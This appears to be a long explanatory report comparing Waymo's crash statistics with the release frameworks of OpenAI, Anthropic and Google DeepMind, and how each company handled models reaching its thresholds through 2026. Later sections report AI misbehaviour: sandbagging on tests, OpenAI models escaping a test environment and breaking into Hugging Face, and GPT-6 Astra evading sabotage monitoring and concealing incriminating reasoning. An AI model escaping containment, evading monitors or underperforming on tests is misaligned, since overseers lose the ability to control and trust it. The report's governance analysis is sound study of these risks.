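Waymo's fleet had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. It had about three crashes with serious injury or death where average drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. Three is a small number and could partly reflect luck, but even with nine such crashes on the same roads, the reduction would still have been about 84%. The count may miss some serious crashes, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

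Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, in the same areas. It adjusts for the fact that its cars spend more time in busy districts, and for injury crashes never reported to the police. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

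Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. The company cites a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall, so the age of the vehicles explains little of the difference.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver where they operate. They don't directly show whether the cars meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. But to match Waymo, careful and competent drivers would need to have injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average rate. Removing alcohol, distraction and fatigue would probably not bring the rate down that far, since together they are factors in only about half of fatal crashes. Waymo therefore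 probably meets the British standard in these five areas, though this inference is rough because it applies a figure for fatal crashes to injury crashes.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. The fleet has driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo and other stopped vehicles. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths and doesn't report them separately.

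This record doesn't apply to other companies' cars, which have different software and sensors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it compares only the mix of crash types. Without mileage data, it can't establish whether any fleet crashes less often than human drivers do.

Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is safe enough before releasing it, using its own acceptance criteria and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It doesn't use these statistics to make that decision, and most of the miles in its public record come from earlier versions.

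### The case for not waiting

If driverless cars are even slightly safer than human drivers, each year of delay means more deaths. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) built a model to compare early and late introduction, and drew attention to cases where a small short-term risk brings larger gains later. Kalra told the San Francisco Chronicle that releasing cars when they were "just better than average" could save hundreds of thousands of lives (Said 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*).

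About 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018. If driverless cars took over half of all driving and were 10% safer than the drivers they replaced, they would save about 1,800 lives a year. Waiting a decade for better cars would then mean about 18,000 more deaths. Deploying the cars earlier would also let engineers use what they learned on the road to improve them sooner.

The calculation assumes that people travel the same distance as before. If cars that are 10% safer lead people to travel 11% further in them, the benefit disappears. The second aim in the British Act covers this possibility because it concerns the safety of the roads as a whole rather than of each mile.

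Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. In the same example, cars that were 90% safer would save about 16,000 lives a year, so a backlash that delayed them by little more than a year would cancel the decade's gain. People tend to tolerate less risk from things they can't control, and the Department for Transport cites research suggesting that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. However, Waymo kept expanding after Cruise collapsed, so a scandal at one company doesn't necessarily set back the whole industry. An industry-wide setback is more likely if several companies put barely adequate cars on the road at once.

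Driverless cars also fail in ways that people rarely do. A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would be unlikely to pull over with the pedestrian under the car. One software fault can also affect thousands of vehicles at once. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and left Waymo cars blocking junctions. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. A fleet can have an excellent injury record despite a fault like this, so a regulator who looked only at the average injury rate would miss it.

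Driverless cars may make some people safer while putting others in more danger. Suppose they reduced a city's road deaths from 100 to 90 a year by saving 20 people in cars but killing 10 more pedestrians and cyclists. The German commission held that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. Under the British draft, ministers would likewise consider whether a car disproportionately increases the risk to any group. In Waymo's five areas, pedestrians have gained even more than other road users, but a regulator would need to check this again for each new company and city.

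## How do AI companies say they decide whether to release a model?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a licence to release a frontier model in the United States or Europe, whereas Waymo needs California's permission to carry paying passengers. Each AI company makes the decision under its own safety framework, a published policy that it wrote and can change. The framework sets out which capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides whether to release the model.

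### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework to September 2023, and OpenAI published its own three months later. The practice spread in May 2024, when 16 companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds.

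The resulting frameworks follow roughly the same steps. A company begins with a threat model, an account of how its AI could lead to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone with a biology degree make a known pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards. If tests suggest that a new model has reached the threshold, staff add safeguards such as misuse filters and protection against theft of the model. Someone then judges whether the residual risk, what remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable, and that person or another signs the decision.

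### Capabilities instead of probabilities

A nuclear regulator would set the limit as a risk threshold, which states how likely and how large a harm can be. For an AI model, the threshold might be at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the model enables a biological attack killing 1,000 people. OpenAI's corresponding capability threshold is met if a model can give novices "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical weapon.

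Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who compared AI with nuclear power and aviation in 2024, thought risk thresholds were better in principle because they address the harm directly. But they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

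Suppose ten people a year try to make such a weapon with the model's help. To keep the added risk within 1 in 1,000, the model may raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000. If safeguards stop 90% of them from getting any help, the company could release a model that raises the chance by up to 1 in 1,000 for anyone it does help. If 100 people try, both limits become ten times lower.

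Nobody knows how many people would try, and the change in their chances of success is hard to measure. By the same arithmetic as for flight software, a company would have to watch about 3,000 novices fail before it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed.

A company that uses a capability threshold doesn't have to do this calculation, but the threshold still depends on a view of how much risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage is also a stand-in for deaths, but the agency published its goals for deaths, so outsiders can check whether the benchmark is strict enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't give an acceptable probability of that harm, so outsiders can't make the same check.

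### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework, which dates from April 2025, covers three areas and sets two capability thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
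| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | It is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | It outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months |

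To decide whether a model reaches the High level on weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021. Using a fixed year keeps the threshold from rising as each generation of AI becomes ordinary.

OpenAI tracks an area only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear weapons fall outside the three tracked areas partly because much of the knowledge needed to study them is classified. OpenAI also stopped tracking political persuasion, which did not fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring. A company that tracks only what it can measure will have consistent thresholds, but it may miss a serious danger that nobody has a good test for.

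At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model, although for self-improvement it requires only protection against theft and other security controls. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025 it had not worked out what the Critical safeguards should be, and promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical.

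### Preset marks and "holistic judgment"

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Testers try to find the most an attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. They treat the result as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model.

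Before testing a model, OpenAI sets the scores that would indicate it may have reached a capability threshold. Staff send the model's results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

The group's finding reflects both the scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so it can differ from a score in either direction.

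There are good reasons to allow this. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work well and still be of little use to a novice at the bench. It may also underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI explains in its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't prove that a model has it. The company says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were.

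However, a threshold set in advance is most useful when the people applying it dislike the result. Drug companies have to name a trial's endpoint before it starts for the same reason. OpenAI doesn't list its thresholds in its framework or specify what evidence would justify disagreeing with a score, so readers can't tell how much discretion the group has.

### From the advisory group to the board

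When an OpenAI model reaches the High capability threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists each way the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against it, and evidence that they work. The report treats harm by malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model causes on its own. For malicious users, staff might argue that the model reliably refuses to help, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers can use it. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more tests, or calls for stronger safeguards.

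The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk. That person also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair. The group can't block a release by withholding its advice, because the chief executive may decide without it.

The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive. In September 2024 the company made it an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require either to approve a release beforehand.

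Everyone in this chain has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, and that the framework was therefore not much of a commitment.

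The criticism is largely right. OpenAI promises to measure each safeguard against an efficacy threshold, but it gives no figure for that threshold or for "sufficiently minimize". The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, has put a number on "extremely improbable".

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. But it applied that limit to models with their safeguards in place, so a dangerous model could pass if its safeguards lowered its score. OpenAI now assesses capability first and safeguards separately. This is clearer, because a filter that somebody might get around can no longer lower the score for a dangerous capability.

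### OpenAI's additions in 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework, but it had added other documents. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The governance framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model. Yet for biological weapons and cyberattacks, the upper two of its three tiers repeat the High and Critical levels almost word for word. OpenAI lowered the number of deaths that counts as severe harm from thousands to about 50 without moving these capability thresholds, which suggests that it had not derived them from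 a particular amount of harm.

In August, after some of its models broke out of a test environment, OpenAI announced that it would revise the older framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI hoped that this documentation would eventually amount to a safety case, like those used in nuclear power and aviation.

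In November, OpenAI described three stages that a model goes through: research in isolated systems, use by OpenAI staff, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's advisory group may examine these decisions, and its board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's extra reviews matter because a model can do damage before it is released to the public. During internal use, it may have access to the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

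### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a table with four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, for instance inside an AI company. The fourth covers automated research, including research on AI itself. For each threshold, the table gives Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the industry.

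For known weapons, Anthropic's own promises are close to its recommendations for developers. It promises to keep its filters, access controls and other protections at least as strong as they are now. It expects these protections to satisfy its recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The gap is much wider for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor a developer's own staff could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. This would require controls that even the developer's chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic's own plan includes security research projects, records of all critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The company says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this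 advanced on its own.

This threshold is unusually specific. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Deciding what the company would have achieved without AI still requires judgement.

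The industry recommendations set a much less specific standard of evidence. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model is over a threshold or which measures would make it safe, so it asks for a strong argument instead. It admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

### Risk Reports and who approves them

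Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public and some that only its staff use. For each threat, the report describes the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

Because these reports don't coincide with releases, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic concludes that a model for internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it then has 30 days to publish an analysis.

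Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The officer also approves individual releases and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after this decision. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. They can request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

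Anthropic has therefore made firmer promises about publishing its reasoning than about how much risk it will accept. Outsiders can more easily spot a bad argument as a result, but a report that candidly describes a high risk could still comply with the policy. Anthropic even promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also discusses models that might resist human control. The company's staff run tests intended to warn them before a model reaches one of these levels.

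When a model reaches one of the company's levels, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case. The company makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. It also requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research.

Google DeepMind's threshold for biological weapons is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's, because it depends on whether a model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. To apply it, staff have to consider both what the model can do and how many people might misuse it. The company doesn't give a number for the harm it would accept.

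| Company | Who makes the decision | Main evidence | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | The board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report, or a separate analysis for a much more capable model | The board and the trust must approve reports that rely heavily on competitors' risks; otherwise the policy gives them no veto |
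| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Early-warning tests and a safety case | The framework gives no separate body this power |

### When a competitor is less careful

All three companies allow themselves to take their competitors into account. They reason from marginal risk, which is how much a product adds to the risk that would exist without it.

One company's safeguards may achieve little on their own, even if the same safeguards would achieve a great deal across the industry. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and 1,000 people try to misuse one. One company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, while the other two companies' safeguards stop 99%. If everyone goes to the company with the weakest safeguards, 100 attempts succeed, and neither of the stricter companies could change that number by tightening its safeguards or loosening them slightly. If the weakest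 safeguards were brought up to 99%, only ten attempts would succeed.

Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace, so it won't commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. In February 2025, Google DeepMind similarly described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what other companies did.

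OpenAI's framework has the most detailed rule for responding to competitors. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had released a similar one, but left out these conditions.

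Each company could justify loosening its safeguards by pointing to the others, until all of them had done so. OpenAI's last condition partly protects against this. In the example, it could reduce its rate from 99% to 91% but not below 90%. If every company followed the same rule, none could drop below the others, and loosening would stop just above the weakest company's level. But if the weakest company had no such rule, it could drop to 80%, and the others could follow it.

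If OpenAI compares each change with the risk at the time, the condition about overall risk can allow a series of small increases that add up to a large one, as in the paradox of the heap. OpenAI could avoid this by comparing every change with the risk in a fixed year, just as it already compares a model's capabilities with the tools of 2021. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges safeguards, so competitors can influence a release even if OpenAI never invokes the special rule.

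The marginal-risk argument is also weaker for accidents than for misuse. A criminal whom one company turns away can go to another, but a company that loses control of its model adds a new danger. If each of three companies has an independent 1% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one is about 3%, so no company can excuse its share of the risk by pointing to the other two.

Anthropic relies more on procedure. If marginal risk plays a major part in its decision, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

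It has made a stricter promise that applies if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In a close race it would probably never have that evidence, so the promise would not apply.

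## What happened when AI models reached the companies' own lines?

When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks in 2023, no model was near the higher thresholds, so promises about them were easy to make. By late 2026 both companies had models at or close to those thresholds. Anthropic had to deal first with biological weapons and then with automated research, and OpenAI with Astra, a model that could break into well-defended computers.

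### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

In its original policy, Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and hoped to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

The first lapses were small. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and staff had not designed one set to give the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the lapses to pose minimal risk. It also extended the deadline to six months because rushing makes the tests worse.

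A harder case came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, starting with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it could not rule that out. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

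Adding safeguards without proof of danger makes sense when they cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth having whenever p is greater than C / L. If C is 1 and L is 1,000, any probability above 0.1% is enough, so nobody has to show that the model is probably dangerous. Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company later said it had been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

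Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft of the model, in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers Anthropic had to guard against. From 14 May it excluded any insider who was sophisticated or worked for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it meant that the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

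### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

The next threshold concerned automated research. Under the policy then in force, a model reached it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document describing the most immediate risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how staff had dealt with them.

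On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The same day, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to publish such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

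Anthropic therefore treated doubt differently in the two cases. It acted as though the model had crossed the biological threshold when it could not rule that out. It found the research threshold hard to rule out, but declared the model below it and wrote a report on a closely related risk. The report gave outsiders some of what an affirmative case would have contained, but the finding rested on the judgement of Anthropic, which would have had more work to do if it had decided that the model crossed the threshold.

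### The rewrite two weeks later

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The old policy had implied that Anthropic would pause training and release if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and version 3.0 dropped that language.

The new version also removed the entry-level researcher threshold, which a model crossed if it could do a junior researcher's entire job. The only remaining research threshold was the old policy's higher one, which a model met by doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case.

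In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant twice the overall progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers, and said that it had always meant this. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from buying more computing power. A model that doubles what researchers get done would then speed up overall progress by only 50%, which is below the threshold.

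Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Governments had also moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Finally, some of the strongest safeguards were more than any company could build alone. RAND, a research institute, had said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

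Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change what counts as evidence, but not to drop the company's response to a threshold that a model has clearly passed. A promise to pause is also still useful when a safeguard is hard to build, because the promise matters most before the safeguard exists. The case for version 3.0 therefore depends mainly on competition. Keeping the promise could make the world less safe if a pause would only let less careful companies take the lead, but if a pause would have persuaded governments or rivals to slow down, Anthropic gave up a valuable promise.

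### The debate over the pause promise

Williams and Freund thought a pause could have had that effect, because it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have led others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will not cause the same alarm. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise.

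They also doubted that the promise had ever been firm. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some of them lost trust in the company's other commitments when it changed the policy.

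Much of their criticism was that Anthropic could still have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every release above a certain level of capability. They also said that if the real problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. The new policy left Anthropic to choose its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its reports, so it would be "grading its own homework". Other companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken their promises without publishing anything more in return.

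Williams and Freund nevertheless ended with a more favourable view than they started with. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, the option they preferred. They also pointed out that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and had promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better ones at a comparable cost.

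They particularly welcomed the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. One goal was to find a way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that would uncover more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme had found together. But the company says the goals are not hard commitments.

Preferring honesty to an empty promise is reasonable, but the argument relies on the prediction that Anthropic would not have kept its word. A company could use the same argument to withdraw any safety promise as soon as it became hard to keep. Williams and Freund themselves said that the value of the change would depend on what Anthropic and its competitors did next.

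### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic declared the redefined threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the newest model's system card (the technical report a company publishes on a model's abilities and safeguards), Anthropic said the model had not met the threshold.

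Both statements can be true because the threshold also counts expected progress, so the company can cross it before any one of its models does. This gives the company time to prepare, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Some outside evidence was consistent with the company's forecast. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

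Under the old policy, this finding could have obliged Anthropic to pause, because the same doubling of progress had defined the higher of its two research thresholds. Under the new policy, the company's own plan once the threshold was met was to pursue the goals in its roadmap. Williams and Freund had reported one of Anthropic's arguments for the change, that heavy consequences discourage a company from declaring that it has crossed a line. The November finding fits that argument, because Anthropic declared the threshold met on a forecast alone, after the consequences had become much lighter. But progress had also sped up, so the lighter consequences may not explain the declaration.

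On 30 November Anthropic announced delays to model releases and training. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He proposed laws that would include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, and said Anthropic had taken the first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

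A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a required one. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted these delays from its plan for the threshold, and the company can end them whenever it likes.

### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI had made a blunter promise to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

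On 6 August 2026, after several days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company isolated the computers used for testing, restricted network access and strengthened encryption. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet these stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

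Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework called for a "halt" for Critical models, but OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. For models that OpenAI only forecast would reach that level, the framework called for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development, which is consistent with the partial pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the delay might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

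OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other tasks involving Astra were waiting until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said it decided to revise the framework because of the early evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had not been monitoring those models because it had underestimated them.

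A later post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), says that the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make the training systems more secure. An accident therefore prompted the most complete stop in the episode, while the framework's threshold had a more limited effect. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

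### The Critical finding

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It had first run the model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it may have learned about some of the flaws in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

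OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several new flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

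Part of the Critical definition concerns attacks on "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many", but it chose the stricter reading even though this made Astra harder to release. The threshold therefore influenced the company's decision.

But in the same post, OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy targets outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of trials and Astra in none. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48% for the older model.)

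Refusing 91.5% of requests means that 8.5% get through. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If a separate filter caught nine in ten of the successes, the chance would fall to about 8%. OpenAI runs filters on top of the model's own refusals, but neither the framework nor the post of 1 September gives a figure that would be sufficient. Readers therefore can't tell whether Astra was safe enough, although they can see that it was safer than its predecessor.

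The evidence about the model's behaviour also had gaps. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring during sabotage when told to, and that it revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to the system card that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings.

It is not clear who accepted the remaining risk. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or name the person who decided. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

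### What OpenAI published before the release

Astra went on sale on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to all paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI continued to restrict Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that had nothing to do with security.

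By then OpenAI had published neither a new framework nor a general standard for safeguards at the Critical level. The nearest thing was a passage in the post of 1 September, which said that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. It didn't say how often a safeguard could fail and still meet either requirement. The system card cited the existing framework, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, was still organised around the High and Critical levels.

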